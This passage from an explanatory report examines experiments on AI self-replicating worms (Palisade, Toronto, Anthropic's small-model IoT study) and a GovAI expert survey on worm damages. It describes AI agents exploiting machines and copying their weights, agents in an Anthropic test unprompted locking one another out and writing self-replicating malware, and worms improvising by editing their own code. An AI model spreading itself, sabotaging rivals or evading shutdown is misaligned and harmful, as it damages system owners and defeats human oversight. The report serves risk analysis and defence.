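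Because of the shared pool, the main runs also could not confirm the researchers' claim that the worm has no single point of failure. They designed the worm so that surviving copies would carry on if defenders shut down some of the infected machines. In the main runs, however, every copy's requests went through the first machine to the researchers' pool, so disconnecting that machine would have cut all the copies off from the model.

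The researchers separately tested whether the worm could install its own model on the five GPU machines, with administrator access already granted. In 32 attempts, the worm installed its own model and started a copy that used it 22 times (69%). It started a copy that relied on an existing model 30 times (94%). They attributed most of the difference to installation problems that better software would probably solve. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which a worm both spreads and sets up its own model throughout an outbreak.

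It is also uncertain how often a worm would find suitable hardware. Guan and colleagues estimate from NVIDIA's revenue that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them large enough for their model. Many of these are presumably in the data centres of cloud and AI companies, which have security staff and a strong interest in knowing who is using their hardware. Ordinary offices may have no such GPUs. A worm could therefore probably use far fewer GPUs than exist worldwide.

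### The researchers' share of the work

The two experiments divided the work between people and AI differently.

| Task | Palisade | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Researchers named it | The worm searched a small network |
| Finding and exploiting the flaw | The agent | The worm, with guidance from the researchers' software |
| Installing the copy | The agent, using a general-purpose scaffold | Researchers' software, with the model solving problems |
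| Getting the model to run | The agent, on a machine with a suitable GPU | Researchers in the main runs, the worm in a separate test |
| Coordinating the copies | Not part of the experiment | Researchers' software |

Several earlier evaluations had concluded that models small enough to run on one GPU were too weak to be a serious threat of this kind. The Toronto group argues that their scaffolds held these models back. The group's own scaffold gave the model technical information when needed and made it abandon approaches that kept failing. The group withheld the details to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm.

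Installation is the clearest example of how a builder can help a worm. The model kept making mistakes when it had to install copies by itself, so the researchers wrote software for the routine parts and left the model to deal with any problems. With this help, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, or 69% in a separate test where it also had to set up its own model. In Palisade's tests, which had no such software, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 30% of the runs in which it had taken control, and Qwen3.6-27B in 57%.

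The comparison is rough because the models and machines differed, but it suggests that careful engineering can make up for a weaker model. A stronger model also seems able to make up for a lack of specialised software, since Claude Opus 4.6 got from control to a working copy 83% of the time without any. Even a careless builder can benefit from switching to better open-weight models as they appear, but a capable builder can also write good software now.

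This also affects how to interpret tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities. A developer who tests a model with a simple scaffold learns what it can do for someone who makes little effort. Guan and colleagues reasonably argue that evaluators should test models together with their surrounding software, but no evaluator can try every scaffold that a skilled team might write in the years after a model's release.

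The AI also did some things that nobody had planned. Some of Palisade's agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from a public source instead of copying them from the first machine. The Toronto worm sometimes changed its own code after a failure, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Such improvisation can help a replicator spread, but it also makes the replicator harder for its builder to predict.

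The Toronto group placed every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it. They counted an infection only when both the worm's records and their own direct inspection of the machine supported it. A builder who released a replicator onto other people's computers could not contain it this way or inspect the machines, and would often have to trust its reports.

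### Soft targets and noisy worms

Outside experts accepted that both demonstrations worked but doubted that they would work as well on real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome might be far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, information technology lecturer Michael Agee made a similar criticism of the Toronto network, which had a flaw on every machine and no active defences. Agee added that basic monitoring could flag activity like the worm's searches and repeated attacks. An expert interviewed for The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) said that the odd behaviour of AI agents can set off security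 defences.

Another objection is that model weights are large. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence argued that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm. Experts quoted in the article expect moving such large files through a monitored company network to produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins also thought that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself currently.

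Both research groups concede much of this. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked the defences of real systems and gave up login details more easily than real web applications usually do. They reply that their main contribution was the replication that follows a break-in, and that AI models are getting better at break-ins. They add that companies routinely move large models and run them on GPUs, so this activity does not always look suspicious. Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately made the worm easy to detect by leaving out any concealment that the demonstration did not need.

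The criticism about noise is therefore weaker against a capable builder than against the two prototypes. A builder who wanted to hide would try to make the worm quieter, although nobody has publicly shown how quiet an AI worm can be and still spread. The weights are a smaller problem for a hybrid worm, which needs them only on its GPU machines. A builder also does not need a model as powerful as Mythos, since the Toronto worm used a much weaker one.

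The criticism about poorly protected targets is stronger, because builders can improve their own software but cannot choose how well other people protect their machines. Guan and colleagues maintain that their central finding does not depend on the limits of this particular worm. That is true of the claim that such a worm is possible, but the 62% figure would probably be much lower on a well-kept network. If only one machine in ten had a flaw that the worm could use, a network of 33 would have about three such machines, and a worm that spread to 62% of them would infect two.

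Experts also disagreed about how much ordinary maintenance would help. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, argued that fixing one flaw achieves little against a worm that can look for another. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy (and is not the Marcus Hutchins who stopped WannaCry), answered that installing updates promptly, using strong passwords and adding a second step at login would still protect people. Both could be right, because the worm used known flaws and poor settings that routine maintenance removes, but an organisation would have to remove nearly all of them on nearly every machine. Stopping a worm whose method of attack doesn't change requires only that everyone install the right update, and WannaCry showed that many organisations fail to do even that.

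Experts also disagree about timing. Watkins expects criminals to use AI to speed up familiar attacks before anyone releases a roaming replicator, and an expert named Horwitz makes a similar forecast in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. This fits the history of ordinary worms, since criminals usually earned more from targeted theft. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is more worried about the longer run and told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Palisade's results support Ladish on the speed of improvement but provide little evidence of how close that point is, because no one in the experiment was trying to shut anything down.

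### Self-replicating code without a request

Palisade and the Toronto group told their systems to replicate, but the agents in the Anthropic test mentioned earlier were given no such instruction. In that test, three Claude agents had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), the agents ran on the same model and at first did not know about one another. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each of several models. They based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use.

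All the tested models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The agents shut down one another's work, locked one another out and wrote increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and agents sometimes apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. More capable models were not always more peaceful, and Mythos-class agents often locked their rivals out before making peace.

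The agents spread programs rather than copies of themselves, on machines where they already had wide access, so the test required much less skill than the Palisade and Toronto experiments. It is evidence that an agent with an ordinary job may be willing to use self-replicating code if something keeps undoing its work. This makes an accidental outbreak somewhat more plausible, though the result is still far from a population of AI agents that spreads between organisations.

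The test suggests that someone who deliberately builds a worm could have trouble controlling its copies. Copies that start with the same goal have less reason to fight, but their instructions or circumstances may diverge as they spread. The Toronto group wrote software that kept two copies from attacking the same machine and let them share what they learned. If such coordination failed, copies might treat one another as obstacles, which would waste computing power and attract attention.

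Anthropic also found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a program the same name. In a third, agents that shared a system for running jobs sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Identical replicators might likewise all fail at once, and a defence that stopped one copy might stop many. The evidence is mixed, however, because Palisade's agents set up their copies in many different ways, and the Toronto worm benefited when a second copy tried a machine that the first had failed to break into.

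### Conditions that nobody has tested

No published experiment has put an AI worm on a network with active defences. The Toronto machines kept ordinary activity logs, but no software blocked the worm and no staff responded to it. Palisade's targets had even less protection. Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many attempts each copy can make before somebody removes it, and neither experiment measured this. A worm that makes three new copies for each old one on an undefended network might make fewer than one on a defended network, and would then die out.

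The experiments were also short, the longest lasting seven days, and the Toronto group deliberately left out features that would have helped copies survive. Over several months, owners restart and replace machines, install updates and change passwords. A copy would have to notice these changes and adapt, and small errors would have time to accumulate. In AISI's component tests of 2025, keeping access to machines was one of the models' weakest skills. An intelligence agency that wanted long-term access would care more about this skill than about how many machines a worm can reach in its first week.

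No one has published results from a builder with a professional team's time and budget. The Toronto paper has six authors, who had 30 GPUs and used an unmodified model. A criminal syndicate with the resources that RAND describes could train a model for the task, write a scaffold for it and repeat the tests until it had fixed the common faults. It would probably do better than either research group on similar targets. It might also do better than these prototypes on defended networks but still fail, because the defenders could also be professionals.

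Researchers could fill some of these gaps without taking unacceptable risks. The Toronto group plans to release its test network, though not the worm, so that others can study defences on it. It is also arranging for vetted researchers to apply for access to the worm. Those researchers could add defensive software, secure most of the machines and have a team of defenders respond while the worm spreads. A simulated network cannot reproduce the variety of real networks or the habits of their users, and no university could responsibly release a worm on a real network.

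## Experiments with small models on cheap devices

The AI models in the Palisade and Toronto experiments ran on powerful GPUs, which most machines lack. If every replicator needed such hardware, defenders could concentrate on the places that have it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October, tested whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. It concludes that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate across internet-of-things (IoT) devices, which are household gadgets with an internet connection, such as smart ovens and TV streaming boxes.

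The study consists of separate experiments with different models. Much of the dispute about it is over whether the results add up to self-replication.

### TV boxes, unfamiliar hardware and a short chain

One experiment tested whether very cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 altogether. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one every two and a half seconds.

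In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware it was tested on. This supports Zhou and Freeman's expectation that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself. However, eight of nine is the share of hardware types on which the model succeeded, not the success rate of a single attempt.

The researchers tested whether a worm could spread across an isolated network of eight cloud machines, each running software that imitates an Android device. They started the worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models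 can also do it, and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 among the models they used.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Much of this is because the chance of failure adds up over several machines. If a model succeeds on each machine 80% of the time, with no second attempts, it reaches all seven machines after the first in only about 21% of trials. At 97% per machine, it reaches them all in about 81% of trials, close to GLM-5.2's four successes in five. With only five trials, though, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

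Small models did better when they left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This is perhaps the study's most interesting result, because small errors can also build up from one copy to the next in a long chain.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. To run a model on smaller hardware, people can round the weights to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, 26 billion parameters take up 104 billion bits, or 13 gigabytes.

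| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Would it run on one device with 4 GB of memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | Yes |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | Only if the device does little else |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | No |
| 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | No |

The 15 TV boxes had 60 gigabytes between them, which is ample for the 4-bit version and barely enough for the 16-bit one.

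Real requirements are higher than the table suggests, because some parts of a model are usually stored with more bits and a running model needs working memory. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a harmless home test inspired by the Anthropic study. Saxton ran a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, while the computer kept doing its normal job. The 4-bit file took up 768 megabytes, about 50% more than the simple calculation predicts, and memory use peaked at about 1.3 gigabytes. Saxton could not run a version with 4 billion parameters, because it would have needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes and the computer had only 3 to spare.

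The small model wrote about 13 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as the TV boxes, and passed six of Saxton's eight checks. But when he gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others, it produced a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. A model that fails at a task this simple is very unlikely to manage a replication.

Saxton concludes that computing power is no longer the hard part. That seems right for a model that dims the lights, but a replicator needs a much more capable model. The models that fit on a single cheap device are far too weak to replicate, and the small models that come closest need several such devices or a better computer.

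### Why copies would multiply slowly

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model takes about 85 minutes to generate 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of English, and about 36 hours to generate 50,000. An agent also has to read the output of its commands, which takes more time. Copying the weights would usually take less time than the agent's reading and writing, since 13 gigabytes would arrive in about three hours over a connection of 10 megabits per second.

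Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to have a doubling time of days. A simple model shows how inference speed could produce that figure. If each attempt at a new copy takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, the population grows by a factor of 1 + *p* every *t* hours, so it doubles every *t* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*) hours. The table applies this formula to the speed of the TV boxes.

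| Tokens written per attempt | Time per attempt | Doubling time if every attempt succeeds | If half succeed | If one in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 85 minutes | 1.4 hours | 2.4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours | 27 hours |
| 50,000 | 36 hours | 1.5 days | 2.5 days | 5.6 days |

These figures assume that suitable targets never run out and that nobody removes a copy, so real doubling times would be longer. The number of tokens per attempt matters as much as the speed. The Toronto worm sent its model hundreds of requests for each target. With 300 requests and 150 tokens per answer, a replicator's model would generate 45,000 tokens, close to the bottom row of the table and to what Zhou and Freeman expect.

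If setup were the only step that ever failed, leaving notes would shorten the doubling time by about 40%, because it raises the setup success rate from 45% to 84%.

Red Code identifies the model on the TV boxes as Gemma4-26B-A4B. By convention, "A4B" means that the model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so a model of the same size that used all of them would probably have been even slower.

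Splitting a model across 15 boxes also makes it less reliable, because the whole model stops if one box goes offline and nothing replaces it. If each box is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time. If each is available 99% of the time, that rises to 86%. People unplug their televisions, move house and restart their routers, so a replicator would need spare devices and a way to reassign the pieces. Each running model would also occupy at least 15 boxes, so there would be far fewer models than infected devices.

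Boxes in different homes would probably also be slower than boxes on one local network. If a token has to pass through all 15 boxes in turn and each transfer over the internet adds 0.05 seconds, each token would take 0.75 seconds longer, and the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens a second. This loss is modest, but an unreliable connection could be a much bigger problem than a slow one.

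### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved. If that rate holds, they expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

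The forecast is plausible, because small models have often caught up with larger ones within months. But it depends on completing a task with many steps. A model may improve steadily at each step for a long time while almost never completing the whole task, then start completing it often after one more modest improvement. In the earlier example with seven machines, raising the success rate per machine from 80% to 90% would raise the chance of reaching them all from 21% to 48%. An extrapolation from separate skills could therefore easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

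Anyone with the same network could test the forecast by running the best small models of December 2026 on it. They would need more than five trials, because a model that reaches every machine half the time has about a 19% chance of doing so in at least four trials out of five, which would make it appear to match GLM-5.2.

Passing the test would still leave much of the original question open. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so, like the 26-billion-parameter model, it could not run on one TV box. It would have to do the whole job at the speed of many cheap devices working together. If every copy took 36 hours and every attempt succeeded, going from one running model to eight would take three rounds, or about four and a half days. The devices would have to stay online throughout, and the model would have to avoid serious mistakes.

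### Objections to the study

Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the imitation Android devices required no login, so the worm did not have to break in, and they treat their results as an upper bound on success in the real world. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Saxton quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

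Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, went much further on the social network X. Nolan quotes him as replying "Yeah, no" to the idea that AI models can spread like worms without data centres. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". He called the experiment "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index summarises his view as a claim that the study showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

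Nobody has shown a model running on cheap devices while it copies itself to more of them. In the Anthropic study, GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself in the strict sense, because it directed the process from a server and set up working models on devices that could not run GLM-5.2. Those models were presumably smaller. Something similar happened in Palisade's tests when Claude installed a Qwen model. The Anthropic study also didn't combine all its parts in one system. Gemma 4 ran on real TV boxes, but GLM-5.2 completed the full process, on imitation devices and with help from a server.

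This also weakens the claim that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. Zhou and Freeman make that claim about a future system whose models all run on the infected devices. In their own experiment, defenders could have stopped the worm by disconnecting one server. Similarly, they could have stopped the Toronto worm in its main runs by disconnecting the first machine.

Kurtzer's complaint about the headline is less fair, since the title only claims that models "may be capable" of replicating and the summary says they may be months away. Still, readers of a warning about smart ovens could easily miss that no oven or TV box was infected. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the Register journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study more favourably, as a reminder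 to watch for capability thresholds.

People launched the programs and told them to spread. This matters mainly when considering an AI that escapes on its own initiative, since a human builder would do both. The missing login matters in either case, because someone or something has to get into each device.

### A capable builder's options

A capable builder could remove some of these limits before release. Months of testing would provide much of what the small models learned from one another's notes, and the builder could train a small model for the few tasks each copy has to repeat. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is based on the general progress of small models, so a specialised one might reach the same level earlier.

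Preparation could also shorten the doubling time by leaving less work to the model. The table above shows a 25-fold difference between attempts that need 2,000 tokens and attempts that need 50,000. But as the builder prepares more of the process in advance, the replicator becomes more like an ordinary worm, which spreads quickly on the devices its author expected and fails on others. Ordinary malware has spread through cheap devices for years. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices without any AI. A builder who only wants to control many such devices may have little reason to put a language model on them.

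The builder cannot control some other limits. Better software can use memory more efficiently, but it cannot add memory to somebody else's TV box, keep the box plugged in or improve the connection between two homes. The builder also cannot decide how many devices have weak security. Nolan notes that many do, but the Anthropic experiment left every device open, so it provides no estimate of how many real devices a replicator could enter.

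The computing power on such devices is also worth very little. At 0.39 tokens a second, 15 boxes together produce about 34,000 tokens a day. By RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that output would cost less than 17 cents. A criminal group with a budget would do better to rent a GPU or use infected machines that have one, as Guan and colleagues proposed. An ordinary personal computer with a good graphics card would also be much more useful than a TV box, and could run a model of this size by itself.

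The study is therefore better evidence about the minimum hardware a small model needs than about the hardware a skilled team would choose. For such a team, cheap devices may be useful mainly as a fallback, because copies on them could keep working, very slowly, after defenders had cleaned up the better machines. However, the slow doubling would also give defenders more time. This fallback would matter only to a builder who cares more about whether copies survive than about what they accomplish. Most criminals and intelligence agencies probably do not, though a hobbyist who finds self-replicating agents exciting might.

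## What surveyed experts expect AI worms to cost

The laboratory experiments of 2026 measured how far AI worms could spread, but not what an outbreak would cost. The most detailed cost estimate comes from Halstead and Righetti's study of worms, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They reviewed past attacks, modelled the risk, and surveyed experts and forecasters.

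The experts' estimates cover worms that people write with AI to encrypt or destroy data. They do not cover self-replicating AI systems, worms that can rework their own code after release, espionage or physical sabotage. The study still matters for a threat model because it shows how assumptions about attackers lead to a dollar estimate, and how much informed people disagree about those assumptions.

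### Who answered, and what they had to assume

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some of them experts in cybersecurity or in AI's effects on it and the rest "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They paid participants about $700 on average. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In a second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only four experts replied.

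The questions concerned elite exploits, the study's term for exploits that give an attacker at least administrator-level control of a remote machine, need no action by the victim, and work on software that runs on more than 10 million systems. One example is EternalBlue, the stolen American tool used in WannaCry and NotPetya. Brokers pay millions of dollars for such exploits, which suggests that very few people can write them.

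Respondents first estimated the risk assuming that AI would improve no further. They then imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to find a suitable flaw and write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they also assumed that the AI was an open-weight model with no safeguards, so every attacker, from hobbyists to the leading states, could use and modify it.

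### From answers to damages

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes that follow RAND's scale. For each class, they multiply the chance that such an attacker could build the worm by the chance that at least one attacker in the class would be willing to release it within a year. If the result for class *i* is *pᵢ*, the chance of an attack by at least one class is 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *p₅*). The expected damages are this chance times the cost of an attack. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack means expected damages of $2 billion.

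The model counts only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might inspire imitators or lead people to improve their defences. Halstead and Righetti, not the respondents, supplied the range of $1–150 billion for the cost of an attack.

The table shows the median answers from the second round, before any help from new AI. Each cell gives the median for the study's authors first, then for the experts, then for the superforecasters.

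| Attacker | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% | 99% / 90% / 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% | 85% / 85% / 99% |
| Group of ten professionals | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| State such as North Korea | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
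| Leading cyber state | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

The authors, experts and superforecasters all agree that the people most willing to release a destructive worm are the least able to build one. They disagree sharply about how willing capable groups are, and a threat model for a capable builder depends heavily on those estimates. The formula gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 4% using the authors' medians, 38% using the experts' and 26% using the superforecasters'. Most of the experts' figure comes from the leading states, while most of the superforecasters' figure comes from criminal groups and second-rank states.

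Individual answers varied even more. For every class of attacker, estimates of willingness ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. Some experts gave a state such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while several others put the chance above 50%.

### A threefold rise in risk

In the first round, respondents also estimated the overall risk without using the model. The table gives their medians for 2026. The baseline chances in the first row follow from the increases Halstead and Righetti report: 3.5-fold for the experts and threefold for the superforecasters.

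| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with the AI capability | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with the AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damages from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

So the chance of a very costly worm roughly tripled, and expected annual damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model gives a smaller increase, roughly $1–10 billion a year, but it counts only the first major worm. The upper ends of its 90% intervals are ten to a hundred times the lower ends.

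The size of the increase seems more trustworthy than the totals. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have cost at least $1 billion each, an average of about $1 billion a year. The respondents' baseline totals are 10 to 15 times as high, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. They give more weight to the estimates based on the first major worm. They combine the respondents' baseline chances with a cost of $10–100 billion per attack and get $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion).

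Forecasts of very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damages, and even the low end equals the whole historical average. Yet Halstead and Righetti treat about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today. People find it hard to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but choosing one over the other here could change the expected damages by billions of dollars a year.

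### How skill and numbers affect the result

The model has no separate term for the number of attackers and treats all members of a class as equally able, an awkward feature that its authors acknowledge. The survey put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If AI taught a quarter of them to write elite exploits, and 8% of those could do the rest of the work, 200 to 2,000 people could build the worm. Read literally, the formula would instead give a 2% chance that the class can attack at all.

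GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* quantifies risk more directly, by estimating how much it grows if AI lets more science graduates make a pathogen. The same approach works for worms. Suppose *N* attackers have the necessary tools, each makes an attempt in a given year with probability *a*, an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each success does damage *D*. Expected annual damages are then *N* × *a* × *s* × *D*, if one attack does not change the odds of the next or the damage it does.

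In the example below, only the attackers' skill changes, and it affects only their chance of success. All the inputs are illustrative. There are 200 attackers, each has a 1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and each successful attack costs $10 billion.

| Assumed skill | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected annual damages |
|---|---|---|---|
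| Low | 1% | 2% | $0.2 billion |
| Moderate | 10% | 18% | $2 billion |
| High | 50% | 63% | $10 billion |

Skill alone makes a 50-fold difference here, but highly skilled groups are much rarer. Ten of them, with the same 1% chance of making an attempt, would cause expected damages of only $0.5 billion a year, a quarter of what 200 moderately skilled attackers would cause. For the totals to match, each successful attack by a highly skilled group would have to cause $40 billion in damage. That is possible, since skill also affects how much harm a worm does.

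The respondents also noted that AI able to write elite exploits would remove the main obstacle for individual professionals. They thought this would raise the risk substantially, because these professionals are numerous and show less restraint than the leading states. They also thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to do enormous damage by accident. The authors, experts and superforecasters differ considerably on which attackers would account for most of the expected damage once AI can write such exploits.

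### Disagreement over releasing models

Respondents compared unrestricted open-weight release with two alternatives. In the first, companies keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and guard against jailbreaks. In the second, defenders get a four-month head start. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted organisations of professional bug hunters use an unrestricted version while the public uses a safeguarded one, and then anyone can download the weights.

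The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each alternative to lower the chance of a $10 billion worm. But estimates of the reduction varied widely, and some respondents expected very little.

Experts who favoured safeguards thought the safeguards would mainly stop individuals, and that a company hosting the model could spot suspicious patterns of use. Sceptics answered that a company cannot easily tell an attacker from a legitimate security researcher. They also expected sophisticated groups to get past the model's refusals, or to steal the weights and sell exploits as a service. Some dismissed the required safety tests as a way for companies to look responsible.

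The case for a head start is that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. Many respondents doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have a lot of software to protect and would struggle to decide which flaws to fix first. Others argued that releasing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely.

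Open release also helps defenders, since it gives all of them the model's full abilities. Whether that outweighs the help to attackers probably depends on timing. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain in the first weeks or months, because AI can speed up the writing of both exploits and fixes but cannot make people install the fixes. They think defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as AI-checked software replaces older versions.

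The survey probably overstates what safeguards on hosted models would achieve now. Respondents had to assume that, under this policy, open-weight models would be no better than the best ones of August 2024. They are now much better, and an attacker refused by a hosting company can use a current open-weight model instead.

### How far to trust the estimates

The headline figures come from at most eight experts. If six people were a random sample of their profession, there would be a 97% chance that the profession's median view lay between their lowest and highest answers. That range is very wide here because the experts' answers were so far apart. The experts also weren't a random sample, because Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach.

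Other surveys have been larger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses. The worm survey had no such stage, so respondents who misread a question couldn't discover their mistake by seeing others' answers.

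The agreement between the three sets of estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. All respondents read the same 16-page summary of the study, and some of the experts had commented on its drafts. The summary left out the authors' figures, which avoided the most obvious kind of influence. But the authors adjusted their estimates towards the survey's where evidence on attackers' skill was thin, and all three versions of the risk model use the authors' range for the cost of an attack. Part of the agreement on the order of magnitude therefore comes from the method.

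The historical record is only a loose check on the survey, because two major worms in about 16 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every two years to one every 66 years. The answers about the AI capability can't be checked at all, because the hypothetical study of late 2025 never took place. The survey still has some value, since a planner who ignores it has to guess the same quantities, but its answers support "a few times riskier" much better than any particular cost estimate.

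### The forecasts and the events of 2026

The respondents gave their headline estimates in the summer of 2025, almost a year before Palisade and the Toronto group published their experiments. They also expected the AI capability to arrive much later than now seems likely. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study's summary and main text differ by a year).

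In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Given known flaws in Firefox, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available. Halstead and Righetti now describe the survey's dates as conservative.

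However, they do not think the survey's condition has been met. None of the exploits they reviewed had all four features of an elite exploit, and the closest one affected software with too few users. Expert teams with large computing budgets also produced these results, whereas the survey's scenario is about moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, so attackers in general did not have it.

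Forecasters have underestimated the pace of related developments as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension may not strictly count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5, but it suggests that such measures were closer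 than the experts thought.

The damage done by worms in 2026 will be harder to compare with the forecasts. Reliable totals take years to compile, and the main academic study of NotPetya's cost appeared in a journal six years after the attack. The AI capability did not become widely available, so the baseline forecasts apply. They put the chance of a $10 billion worm at about 5% or 12%, depending on the group. Both groups thought such a worm unlikely, so its absence would be almost no evidence of which group was right.

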